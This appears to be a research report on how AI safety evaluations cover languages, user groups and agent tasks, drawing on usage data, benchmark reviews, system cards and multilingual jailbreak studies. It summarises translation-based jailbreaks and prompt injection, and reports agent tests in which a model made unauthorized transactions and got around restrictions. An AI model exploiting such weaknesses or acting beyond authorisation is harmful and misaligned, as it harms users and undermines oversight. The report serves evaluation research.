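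In the November data, the roughly 3,000 tasks outside the top ten shared the other 76 percent of Claude.ai conversations, an average of about one conversation in 4,000 for each task. If an evaluator drew 1,000 test items in proportion to this traffic, at least three quarters of these tasks would probably get no items. Many tasks are similar, so a model that handles one safely may well handle similar ones safely too. But these figures combine all languages and kinds of user, and splitting each task by language and user would make the shares much smaller.

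The published figures leave out the rarest uses because of rules that protect people's privacy. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that Anthropic gives usage only for tasks with at least 15 conversations or five different accounts. By their count, that covers 17.2 percent of the tasks in O*NET. The other tasks may have no use, or too little to publish. OpenAI's minimum group sizes have a similar effect.

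Even without those rules, a cell that receives one message in 10,000 would have only about ten in a monthly sample of 100,000, and that count could range from about 4 to 17 by chance.

An evaluator can't fill this gap by multiplying the published shares together, because people use the models for different things in different countries and at different ages. In the second quarter of 2026, creating, finding and analyzing images and other media made up 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. Anthropic found that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest incomes, while personal use is highest in rich ones.

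OpenAI doesn't publish the separate shares for teenagers, Swahili and health that one would multiply to estimate how common health questions from Swahili-speaking teenagers are. Its data leave out users under 18, its February tables have no column for language, and its published topics don't separate health from other practical guidance.

### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside the companies can read and reuse the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if they agreed to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed. The original version contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). Wan and colleagues used a later version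 with 3.2 million.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains 1 million conversations from a demonstration of the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Visitors to such a site may be testing the models more than relying on them, so their requests could be a poor guide to what people ask when they need help.

WildChat has its own biases. People who know that strangers may read their conversations will probably avoid some sensitive subjects, often the ones safety evaluators care about most. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67 percent of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. WildChat also contains very little agent work. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, still found it useful for predicting how often models misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but much less useful for predicting failures linked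 to agent tasks.

These collections are large but contain few usable examples of many work activities. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million public conversations, including both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for examples of 2,087 work activities. They found at least 50 usable requests for each of 143 activities. They estimate that a much more expensive search would raise that number to 806, or 39 percent of the total. For the rest, an evaluator would have to write test items or get them elsewhere.

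### People and uses that the records miss

OpenAI excludes from its usage statistics deleted conversations, accounts it has banned or deactivated, and users who have opted out of letting the company train models on their messages. It has good reasons for these exclusions, but they could make misuse look rarer than it is. If OpenAI bans someone for trying to plan a crime with ChatGPT, that person's messages disappear from the statistics. People may also be more likely to delete conversations about embarrassing subjects.

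Published usage records cover only part of business use. The main Signals data exclude enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. Anthropic publishes figures for its API, but only for traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Those records also describe requests from a company's software, which may reveal little about the person using it. For example, records from a school health app might show health questions but not that the users were fifteen.

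There may be no central record of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital or a criminal can run one on private computers without the developer seeing any of the conversations. Researchers can count downloads, but a download might lead to one conversation or to a million.

Usage records show the language people write in, which may not be the one they prefer. A Swahili speaker who gets poor responses in Swahili may switch to English and be recorded as an English user. Speakers may have reason to switch because, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), models tend to be less accurate in languages with less text to learn from. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

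If evaluators use these records to decide how much to test each language, they could make poor performance in some languages more persistent. Poor performance reduces a language's share of traffic, and a small share means few test items, which makes the developer less likely to notice the poor performance. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and the fast growth of Burmese and Uzbek on ChatGPT shows that low use doesn't have to be permanent.

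Traffic also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product, including people who can't afford it, have no reliable internet connection or don't trust it. Some of them will become users, and they may want different things from earlier users. Anthropic found that personal matters made up 38 percent of conversations for people who had signed up for Claude a year earlier and 44 percent for the newest users. In poorer countries, where few people use Claude so far, technically skilled early adopters still dominate. Weighting tests by today's traffic from those countries would therefore underrepresent the personal and medical questions that later users are likely to bring.

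## Reviews of published safety tests

Several groups of researchers have counted what published safety tests include. Comparing their counts with usage records gives a rough idea of which contexts get too little testing. Reviewers often record the language of a test but rarely separate chat from agent work, and there seems to be no published count by kind of user.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations that had been run on generative AI systems. Most tested only text. Four tested audio and none tested video, although systems that produced convincing speech and music already existed. Few dealt with malicious use or with threats to people's autonomy, such as a chatbot that wins someone's trust and then nudges them toward unsafe behavior. Even areas with many evaluations could be covered narrowly. Of the 95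 evaluations of toxicity and of how models represent different groups, about 23 percent measured bias through the same association, between occupation and gender.

Rauh and colleagues also describe a "context gap", but they use "context" differently, to mean how people interact with a system and how it affects society. They say most evaluations leave this out and examine only the model's output. An English-only study of adults using a chatbot would help close that gap, but it would not cover Swahili speakers or teenagers.

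### English and other languages

The most detailed count by language is in *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 144 openly available text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 (78.5 percent) were only in English, ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. By contrast, fewer than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in English. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators machine-translated the test cases from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

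Yong and colleagues counted research papers instead of datasets. They searched conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much of the research on language processing appears, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They found nearly 300 and removed the 28 percent unrelated to language model safety, which left just over 200. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English was studied nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language.

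The gap between the number of English-only papers and the number of others grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the whole field also grew, so the wider gap is not by itself evidence that the imbalance in proportions persisted. If there had been six English-only papers and one other in 2020, and 120 English-only papers and 37 others in 2024, the gap would have grown by the same amount while the English-only share fell from 86 to 76 percent. Yong and colleagues report that the imbalance in proportions has persisted too.

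The review also found that 50.6 percent of the English-only papers never name the language they studied, while all the papers that cover other languages do. Readers of those English-only papers could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

Safety papers mostly study languages other than English in large groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A paper that broad has little room to examine what is dangerous or offensive in Afrikaans. Papers on a single language other than English were 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop instead of a main conference. Yong and colleagues suspect that reviewers may prefer papers on many languages, but they could not check this because they reviewed only published papers.

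### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. The number of papers grew noticeably from late 2023. Their datasets cover 111 languages, though one dataset alone covers 107. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18. Burmese, one of the languages whose share of ChatGPT users has grown fastest, appears in only one.

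*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers selected from about 1,500 search results. It lists tests that researchers built around local harms in 2025 and 2026, including tests for Indonesian, Kazakh and several South Asian languages. African languages still have far fewer such tests, and translation is still the main way to make a new dataset.

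Researchers therefore produce more safety tests in other languages than they did a few years ago. Whether the gap has narrowed is unclear, because English-only work has probably grown too and neither review counted it. None of the reviews repeats the comparison by Yong and colleagues for 2025 or 2026.

### Chat, agents and users

Yu and colleagues come closest to counting benchmarks by setting. They found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, or 68 percent, use isolated single-turn exchanges. The other 67 could include both long conversations about a breakup and agent tasks with access to someone's email, so the count doesn't show how many benchmarks test agents.

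Some safety tests of agents are fairly large. *Lumen-bench* (2026) lists AgentHarm, with 110 basic harmful behaviors, and OpenAgentSafety, with more than 350 tasks, and notes that these evaluations mainly use English. MAPS is an exception, extending four agent benchmarks to 12 languages.

Counting by user group is harder because most tests don't specify a user. Röttger and colleagues found 33 datasets on social bias, but these mostly test what a model says or decides about groups of people, not how it responds when a member of the group asks for help. A model could write about teenagers without prejudice and still give a 14-year-old dangerous dieting advice.

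Röttger and colleagues note that the growing number of tests with elaborate attacks may suit skilled adversaries but miss the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm. They want test creators to state which kinds of user each test represents, which would also make it possible to count the tests for each kind. In *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that existing benchmarks inadequately cover the risks to children and adolescents. This seems likely, but it is a general judgment rather than a count.

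### How the choice of sources affects the counts

The reviewers used quite different methods to decide what to include.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | How they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | Over 200 evaluations, 2018–2023 | Keyword searches, system cards, citations and public submissions; publications in English only |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open text datasets, 2018–2024 | A starting list of 44, then 51 suggestions from the research community and 49 found through citations |
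| Yong and colleagues | Just over 200 papers, 2020–2024 | ACL venues; "safe" or "safety" in the abstract |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 benchmarks | Keyword searches, until further benchmarks showed no new patterns; papers in English only |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 papers, 2021–2025 | Google Scholar, an AI search tool and the sources of Röttger and colleagues |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | 50 papers on low-resource languages | Keyword searches of three databases, then screening by a Claude model and by the researchers; studies in English only |

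Some of these choices probably make English look more dominant than it is. Reviewers who read only English-language publications will miss a Chinese test described in a Chinese journal. Searches for "safe" or "safety" also miss the many papers on hate speech or toxic language that don't use those words, and much of the work on African languages is about hate speech. Röttger and colleagues avoided keyword searches partly for this reason.

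The choice of venue, by contrast, probably led the survey to understate the share of English-only work in the whole field. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believed that research there covers more languages than research at the big machine learning conferences.

Nobody knows the combined effect of these errors, but they would have to be very large to overturn the main result. Röttger and colleagues would have had to miss 82 datasets that include other languages, and no English-only ones, for the true English-only share to be 50 percent instead of 78.5.

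The smaller figures are less reliable. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of problem. This is a sensible way to find out which problems exist but a poor way to estimate how common each one is, and they describe their exact counts as indicative. Krasnodębska and colleagues say they excluded papers on only one language, yet they count ten single-language datasets, so it is unclear what their totals represent. They also took 19 candidate papers from the sources of Röttger and colleagues, so the two reviews partly cover the same datasets.

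### Why translated datasets cover less than they seem to

A multilingual safety dataset is often a single English dataset translated into each language, so it has far fewer distinct prompts than items. XSafety, the prompt set used to compare ChatGPT, PaLM-2, Llama-2 and Vicuna, has 28,000 items according to *BabelSafe* (2026), but these are 2,800 prompts in ten languages.

MultiJail, another widely used set, has 315 unsafe English prompts that people translated into nine other languages, including Swahili, so its 3,150 items contain only 315 different requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the prompts cover 18 categories of risk. An even split would give each category about 17 prompts per language. A model that handled all 17 safely in Swahili could still fail on up to about 16 percent of Swahili requests in that category.

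The repetition also makes the average across languages less precise than the number of items suggests, because a model that fails on a request in one language is more likely to fail on the same request in another. Suppose a dataset has *n* requests in *L* languages, and the results for any two versions of the same request have a correlation of ρ. The average is then about as precise as it would be with this many independent items:

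$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nL}{1 + (L - 1)\rho}$$

If the correlation in MultiJail were 0.5, its 3,150 items would provide as much information as about 573 independent items, or 315 if the correlation were 1.

The more serious problem is that the original prompts leave out local content. In Southeast Asia, as Yong and colleagues mention, people use "banana" as an insult for someone of Asian descent who they think has given up their own culture. Someone writing an English test in California would probably never think to include it, and translating the test into more languages won't add it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) criticizes XSafety, MultiJail and similar benchmarks for relying mainly on translated English data that lacks such content.

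Translation can also damage test prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe machine translations with grammatical errors and shifts in meaning, especially in low-resource languages. If translation turns a harmful request into nonsense, a model may respond harmlessly only because the request is unintelligible, which raises its safety score.

Human checks of responses can miss translation errors. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports a human check of a 3 percent sample of responses, but the checkers read them in English machine translation. They could confirm that the grades fit the translations, but not that the translations were accurate.

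Translated prompts are useful for comparing a model's responses across languages. When a model receives the same request in English and Bengali, a difference in its responses is more likely to come from the language than from the subject. But a good result shows only that the model responds safely in Bengali to the risks that concern English-speaking researchers.

### Counting datasets and measuring coverage

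To measure coverage, a reviewer has to examine the part of each dataset that covers one language, and ideally the part that covers one cell. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, did this for Hausa, Swahili and French in 20 datasets. Swahili appeared in ten of them and French in eight. But four of the Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, labeled differently by different researchers, so a model that does well on two of them has not really passed two independent tests.

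Coverage was worse for Hausa. Of six kinds of harm, only hate speech and harassment had any data originally written in Hausa by people, and no dataset had any Hausa material on self-harm. One benchmark's public release contained 300 Hausa items, though the paper about it describes 986. UbuntuGuard, which covers ten African languages, set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili translations of its policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the release includes both. Counting datasets by language would make Swahili and Hausa look equally well covered.

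French did better overall but had no original data on misinformation, whereas Swahili had some because researchers had studied posts about an election. The amount of text available in a language is therefore only a rough guide to which harms its tests cover. These findings come from three languages, and usually only one person assessed each part of a dataset, so a second assessment could change the details.

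A count of datasets also doesn't show how often developers use them. Röttger and colleagues examined the release documents for 29 leading models as of July 2024. Developers had reported results on only 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared only once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six. Some of the 144 datasets came out too late for these models, but most of the rest were also missing from the release documents. If the datasets that developers prefer are nearly all in English, English makes up more than 78.5 percent of the testing, and a new dataset in a language such as Hausa won't change that until developers use it.

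Developers also use unpublished tests. Of the 16 releases that reported any safety results, 11 used undisclosed data, and three of those used no other data. A review of open datasets can't include these tests, so the only public evidence of what they cover is what developers choose to report.

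## What developers report when they release a model

People outside a company rely mainly on the system card for evidence of how it tested a new model. Companies don't always publish one on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but in spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google has since published cards for newer models, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

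The cards also differ in how much they contain. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model lacked a lot that Anthropic's cards include. The table compares the safety tests in a later card from each company.

| | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in harmful-request tests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | Not stated in the test descriptions |
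| Kinds of harm | 16 policy areas | Several categories, with extra tests on self-harm and violence |
| Single messages | Harmful and harmless requests in all 16 areas | Fixed jailbreak prompts; requests that combine text and images |
| Longer conversations | Simulated users who steer toward harm | Hard examples from real use; simulated users; automated attackers |
| Agent work | Malicious coding and computer use, influence campaigns, prompt injection | Harmful requests, workplace tasks, prompt injection |
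| Users under 18 | No separate score for minors as users | Six categories |
| Number of items | Stated for agent and election tests, but not for the main harmful-request test | Stated for some agent tests, but not for the hard examples from real use |
| Breakdown | One overall score, plus separate scores for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and elections | Separate scores by category |

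(In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it.)

OpenAI's breakdown of its workplace tests shows why separate scores are useful. The tasks give an agent chances to do something the user didn't want. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8 percent of cases when it had no instructions about asking for confirmation. The rate was 38.0 percent for unauthorized transactions and 0.4 percent for getting around restrictions. A company that planned to let the model make purchases would have underestimated its risk by about half if it had seen only the overall rate.

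### A weak category behind a score of 97.84 percent

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of harmful requests across seven languages, with a margin of error of 0.12 points. But the model failed to respond appropriately more than 25 percent of the time in conversations about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

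An overall score of 97.84 percent means the model failed on 2.16 percent of the test. Because it failed on more than 25 percent of drug questions, they must have made up less than 8.6 percent of the test. Anthropic doesn't give their exact share, but its later cards list 16 policy areas. If each area had an equal share, drug questions caused more than 70 percent of the failures, and the model failed on only about 0.6 percent of the other questions. At that share, the model would still have scored about 93 percent overall if it had failed on every drug question.

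Anthropic also published the scores by language, which ranged from 97.53 percent in Chinese to 98.06 percent in Hindi. The weakness doesn't show up in these scores either, presumably because each language had a similar mix of subjects, so the drug questions lowered all seven scores by about the same amount. Mythos Preview scored higher, at 99.14 percent, on a set of more difficult prompts. That set was only in English and had no questions about illegal substances.

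Anthropic disclosed the problem in the text below the tables. The company had just added the category, partly to help improve later models. The weakness probably affected few ordinary users, since Mythos Preview was available only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

A table by policy area would have revealed this weakness, but it could still hide one that affects a single language. Seven languages and 16 areas make 112 combinations. Suppose a model starts failing on an extra quarter of the requests in one combination, such as Hindi questions about drugs. If all combinations have the same number of items, the overall score falls by 0.2 points, the Hindi score by 1.6 and the drug score by 3.6. Only a table by both language and area would show the full drop of 25 points.

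### Less detail in later cards

Anthropic's next cards contain less of this detail. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower than other recent models, which Anthropic attributed mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating. Anthropic published a separate score for disordered eating, 96.89 percent without added instructions, but none for illegal substances. The Fable 5.1 card also lacks a score for illegal substances, although Anthropic says that area caused most of the model's 1.67-point drop from Opus 5. If illegal substances make up one sixteenth of the test, Fable 5.1 must have scored more than 13 points lower than Opus 5 in that area.

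Neither card breaks down the main result by language, as the Mythos Preview card did.

They also don't state how many requests the main test contains, but the margins of error allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic used the usual formula at 95 percent confidence, the ±0.16 points for Opus 5 imply about 53,000 responses, and the ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 imply about 3,600. If those 3,600 responses were spread evenly over the 112 combinations, each would have about 32. A model that passed all 32 could still have a failure rate of up to 9 percent. There may be even fewer distinct requests, because the same request can appear in several languages.

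Scores from different cards aren't always comparable, even for the same model. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.51 percent on claude.ai in July and 99.54 percent in September. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on claude.ai in either card. The company attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests.

### Long conversations, agents and minors

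A model that handles single messages well may do much worse in a long conversation. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 99.28 percent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout in only 69 percent of longer conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 9 points. With claude.ai's standing instructions, the figures rose to 100 and 90 percent. The gap was similar for child safety, where the model scored 100 percent on single messages and 86 percent on longer conversations without those instructions.

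Part of the difference comes from how the test works. Anthropic's experts write a description of a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer the conversation toward harm. A conversation counts as a failure if it contains a single inappropriate response, so the scores don't show how often Opus 5 fails people in ordinary long conversations. Anthropic could simulate teenagers or Swahili speakers the same way with little extra work, but it doesn't list the kinds of user it simulated.

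The agent tests contain far fewer distinct requests than the main chat test. For malicious coding, Anthropic used 61 prompts, such as requests for malware or software to monitor someone secretly. It ran each prompt ten times, which shows how consistent the model is but doesn't cover new kinds of request. Opus 5 refused 89 percent of the time. A separate test of computer use had 112 tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services, and Opus 5 refused 93.75 percent of them. OpenAI tested Astra on a larger set of 1,810 prompt-injection attacks and predicted its misbehavior by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

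OpenAI's card is more informative about teenagers. Besides self-harm and eating disorders, its tests cover sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, age-restricted goods, and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran them with its protections for minors in place, so the results apply to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. They may not apply to a 15-year-old it mistakes for an adult.

Judging by how Anthropic describes the results, its "child safety" tests mostly concern people who might use Claude to exploit children, for example by asking how to evade systems that detect abuse images. A good score on these tests is little evidence of how Claude treats a teenager who asks for dieting advice.

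### Languages tested for capability and for safety

Developers often test what a model can do in more languages than they use to test its safety. The Opus 5 card includes results for three multilingual capability tests: GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. GMMLU, a general-knowledge exam, is available in 42 languages, including Swahili, while the main safety test covers seven languages.

One reason is that knowledge exams are easier to grade. GMMLU is multiple choice, so a program can mark the answers in any language once someone has translated the questions. In a safety test, a person or judge model has to read the response and decide whether it would help someone cause harm. This judgment is harder when the harm depends on slang or local law.

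A model's exam scores in a language don't measure how it handles harmful requests in that language. A more capable model could be more dangerous, because it can give clearer instructions when its safeguards fail. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, though it says Claude usually responds in the language the user writes in.

OpenAI's tests may include more languages than readers can tell. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as built for use "around the world", and the company bases many of Astra's hard prompts on real conversations. Some of those prompts are probably not in English, since many ChatGPT users write in other languages. But OpenAI doesn't publish a count by language, so there could be hundreds in Portuguese or none.

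### What the guidance recommends

The most detailed recommendations come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers tests for advanced hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends publishing results by language, kind of harm and method of attack instead of as a single aggregate score, and reporting how much the graders disagreed.

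The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to check judge models separately in each language before relying on them. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, judge models differed materially from human experts in several languages, especially Japanese and Telugu. If a judge model misses harmful responses in Telugu, the tested model will look safer in Telugu than it is.

Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests dividing them into tiers:

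- Full testing for high-priority languages, chosen for reasons such as their number of speakers and the presence of people likely to misuse a model.
- Basic testing for a second group.
- A minimum level of safety for low-resource languages, along with research to improve testing in them.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing jailbreaks in a broader range of languages, because attackers can use any language, however rare in ordinary use. Attackers can also mix languages in one message or write a language in a different script. The Forum therefore wants native speakers to design attacks and write original test items.

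Another recommendation is to test the model and the finished product separately, so that developers can tell which one caused a failure. Anthropic's recent cards partly do this by giving results with and without claude.ai's instructions. However, Anthropic leaves out other safeguards in the real product, such as real-time monitoring.

The Forum's recommendations are voluntary. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should match their tests of the most capable models to the expected context of use, for example by giving a model tools equivalent to those it will have in use. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code. Realistic tools would make agent tests more representative, but a developer could provide them and still write every task in English.

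### How well the reasons for narrow reporting hold up

The shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle to testing models on questions about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum explains that testing in each language requires native speakers who also understand chemistry, biology or nuclear technology. Few people can judge both the Swahili and the virology in a response. Export rules may also restrict who can review the material in other countries. These problems matter much less for ordinary questions about drugs, dieting or self-harm. A clinician in Nairobi could help grade answers to those in Swahili without handling weapons secrets.

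Cost explains the small number of long conversations and agent tasks better than it explains the small number of languages in the main test. If the estimate of 53,000 responses for Opus 5 is about right, the same number of responses would cover 50 languages with about 1,000 in each. Translating the prompts and checking the grades would cost extra. A developer could start with a small sample in each new language and expand the test where the results look bad.

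Developers also have good reasons to keep test prompts private. If the prompts leak into training data, a model may learn to handle them without becoming safer on other requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such leaks are harder to detect in multilingual tests, many of which are translations of older English ones. Prompts about weapons can also be dangerous, and each translator or annotation company that handles them makes a leak more likely.

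This is a reason to withhold the prompts, but developers could still publish the number of items and the score for each language and policy area. The Frontier Model Forum itself calls for standard disclosure of methods and aggregate results while sensitive items stay private. Publishing a low score for one language could show attackers where to look, which may justify delaying publication while the developer fixes the problem. But attackers can often find such weaknesses by translating a few requests.

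Finally, companies run tests that they don't report. Anthropic used its new set of long conversations about elections internally for a couple of model launches before publishing any results, to make sure the test worked. So Anthropic may have tested Claude's safety in Swahili even though the main safety test doesn't include it. But a hospital in Tanzania that is choosing a model can't use results it hasn't seen, and would have to run its own tests.

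## Experiments that repeat the same request in many languages

A hospital in Tanzania could compare a model's safety in Swahili and English by translating a set of English requests and sending the model both versions. Since the model and the requests stay the same, any difference in the results should come from the language. Researchers have run many experiments like this since 2023. Some found that models give far more harmful responses outside English, some found almost no difference, and some found models that do worse in English.

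Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of models and requests. The rest comes from the method, because the comparison is fair only if the translation keeps the request's meaning, the model understands the translation, and the grader is equally reliable in every language.

### The 2023 result for GPT-4

The best-known figure comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong, Menghini and Bach. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They translated the responses back into English and sorted them by hand according to whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear response. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 percent of the instructions in English, but with 79 percent in low-resource languages.

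The 79 percent figure includes every instruction that worked in at least one of four languages. The rates for single languages were 53 percent in Zulu, 43 percent in Scots Gaelic, 29 percent in Hmong and 16 percent in Guarani, an average of 35 percent. The combined figure makes sense for a stress test, because an attacker can try all four languages, but it overstates how often the model would engage with a harmful request from someone who speaks only Zulu.

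In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the responses were unclear. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the text. The low rates of harmful responses in those languages may therefore reflect GPT-4's poor grasp of the languages more than good safeguards.

Translation alone is less effective at jailbreaking later models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models with single messages translated into four African languages, and only DeepSeek's model gave harmful responses more than 10 percent of the time.

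### A joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models from 2024, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

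The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, using people and machines, and native speakers checked the translations. A judge model graded every response, but people at the institutes reviewed the grades and made the final decisions.

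On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't specify which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages, also had worse results than English.

The differences between kinds of harm were larger. Both models were weakest against prompts designed to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of these. On privacy, however, English did worse than some other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best of them for one model and 14 points below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, because the best result is partly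 luck, but it is still surprising that English wasn't ahead.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested most languages only once, with few graders for each, and used only part of the prompts in some. The exercise was mainly meant to work out a common method. Still, it had native speakers grading in every language, which most larger studies lack.

### Testing 79 languages

Welo Data (2025) ran a much broader test, covering ten leading models in 79 languages. It used 210,000 combinations of model and prompt, or about 266 prompts per model in each language, on subjects such as self-harm, violence, hate and misinformation. Welo Data, which belongs to the translation company Welocalize, sells multilingual data and testing to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they conclude that they need more multilingual testing. That is a good reason to look closely at the test's design.

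*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) describes a direct test of whether translating a refused English prompt could produce an unsafe response. An automated grader scored the responses, and Welo Data reports high agreement between the grader and human experts. It also reports that prompts with a safe response in English often got an unsafe one in another language.

Results are hard to interpret when an experiment keeps only the prompts that got safe responses in English, because chance alone can make the responses in another language look less safe. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 20 percent of prompts in both English and Bengali, and which prompts those are is random each time. After keeping only the prompts with safe English responses, an evaluator will find that 20 percent of the Bengali responses are unsafe, as if translation had raised the rate from 0 to 20 percent.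 But if the evaluator sent the same prompts in English again, 20 percent of those responses would be unsafe too. The fair comparison is between the Bengali rate and the rate in this second English run.

Selecting prompts this way also excludes every prompt that got an unsafe response in English, so it can't show that a model is safer in Bengali than in English.

But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Welo Data (2026) also reports that the rate of unsafe responses about hate and discrimination was below 10 percent in English and between 40 and 50 percent in several low-resource languages. This comparison is fairer because the English rate isn't fixed at zero by design. Some of the ten models were about as safe in low-resource languages as in English, while others were much less safe.

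### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Koyejo and colleagues tried to separate the causes of unsafe responses with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

The researchers used the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration responded to each prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million responses in all.

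The calculation subtracts the hardness of the prompt, β, from the model's general robustness, θ. A logistic function, σ, turns the difference into the probability of a safe response. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent. A model with θ = 2 would respond safely to a prompt with β = 0 about 88 percent of the time in English.

For other languages, the researchers also subtract γ, how much harder that language makes every prompt. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili, the result falls from 2 to 1.5 and the probability of a safe response drops to 82 percent.

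The last term, τ, applies to one prompt in one language. If τ is 3 for this prompt in Swahili, the result becomes −1.5 and the probability falls to 18 percent, even though nothing is unusual about the model, the English prompt or most other Swahili prompts.

The full formula for model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(\alpha_i\, x)$$

where

$$x = \theta_j - \beta_i - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL} + \delta_{jL}$$

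Here δ allows a particular model to be stronger or weaker in a particular language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values would leave every prediction the same. Koyejo and colleagues therefore choose 40 prompts that behave similarly across languages and assume that the τ values for these prompts are close to zero. They also assume that most other τ values are small unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. The estimates depend on these choices. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ overlapped far more than they would by chance but were not identical.

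### What the last term reveals

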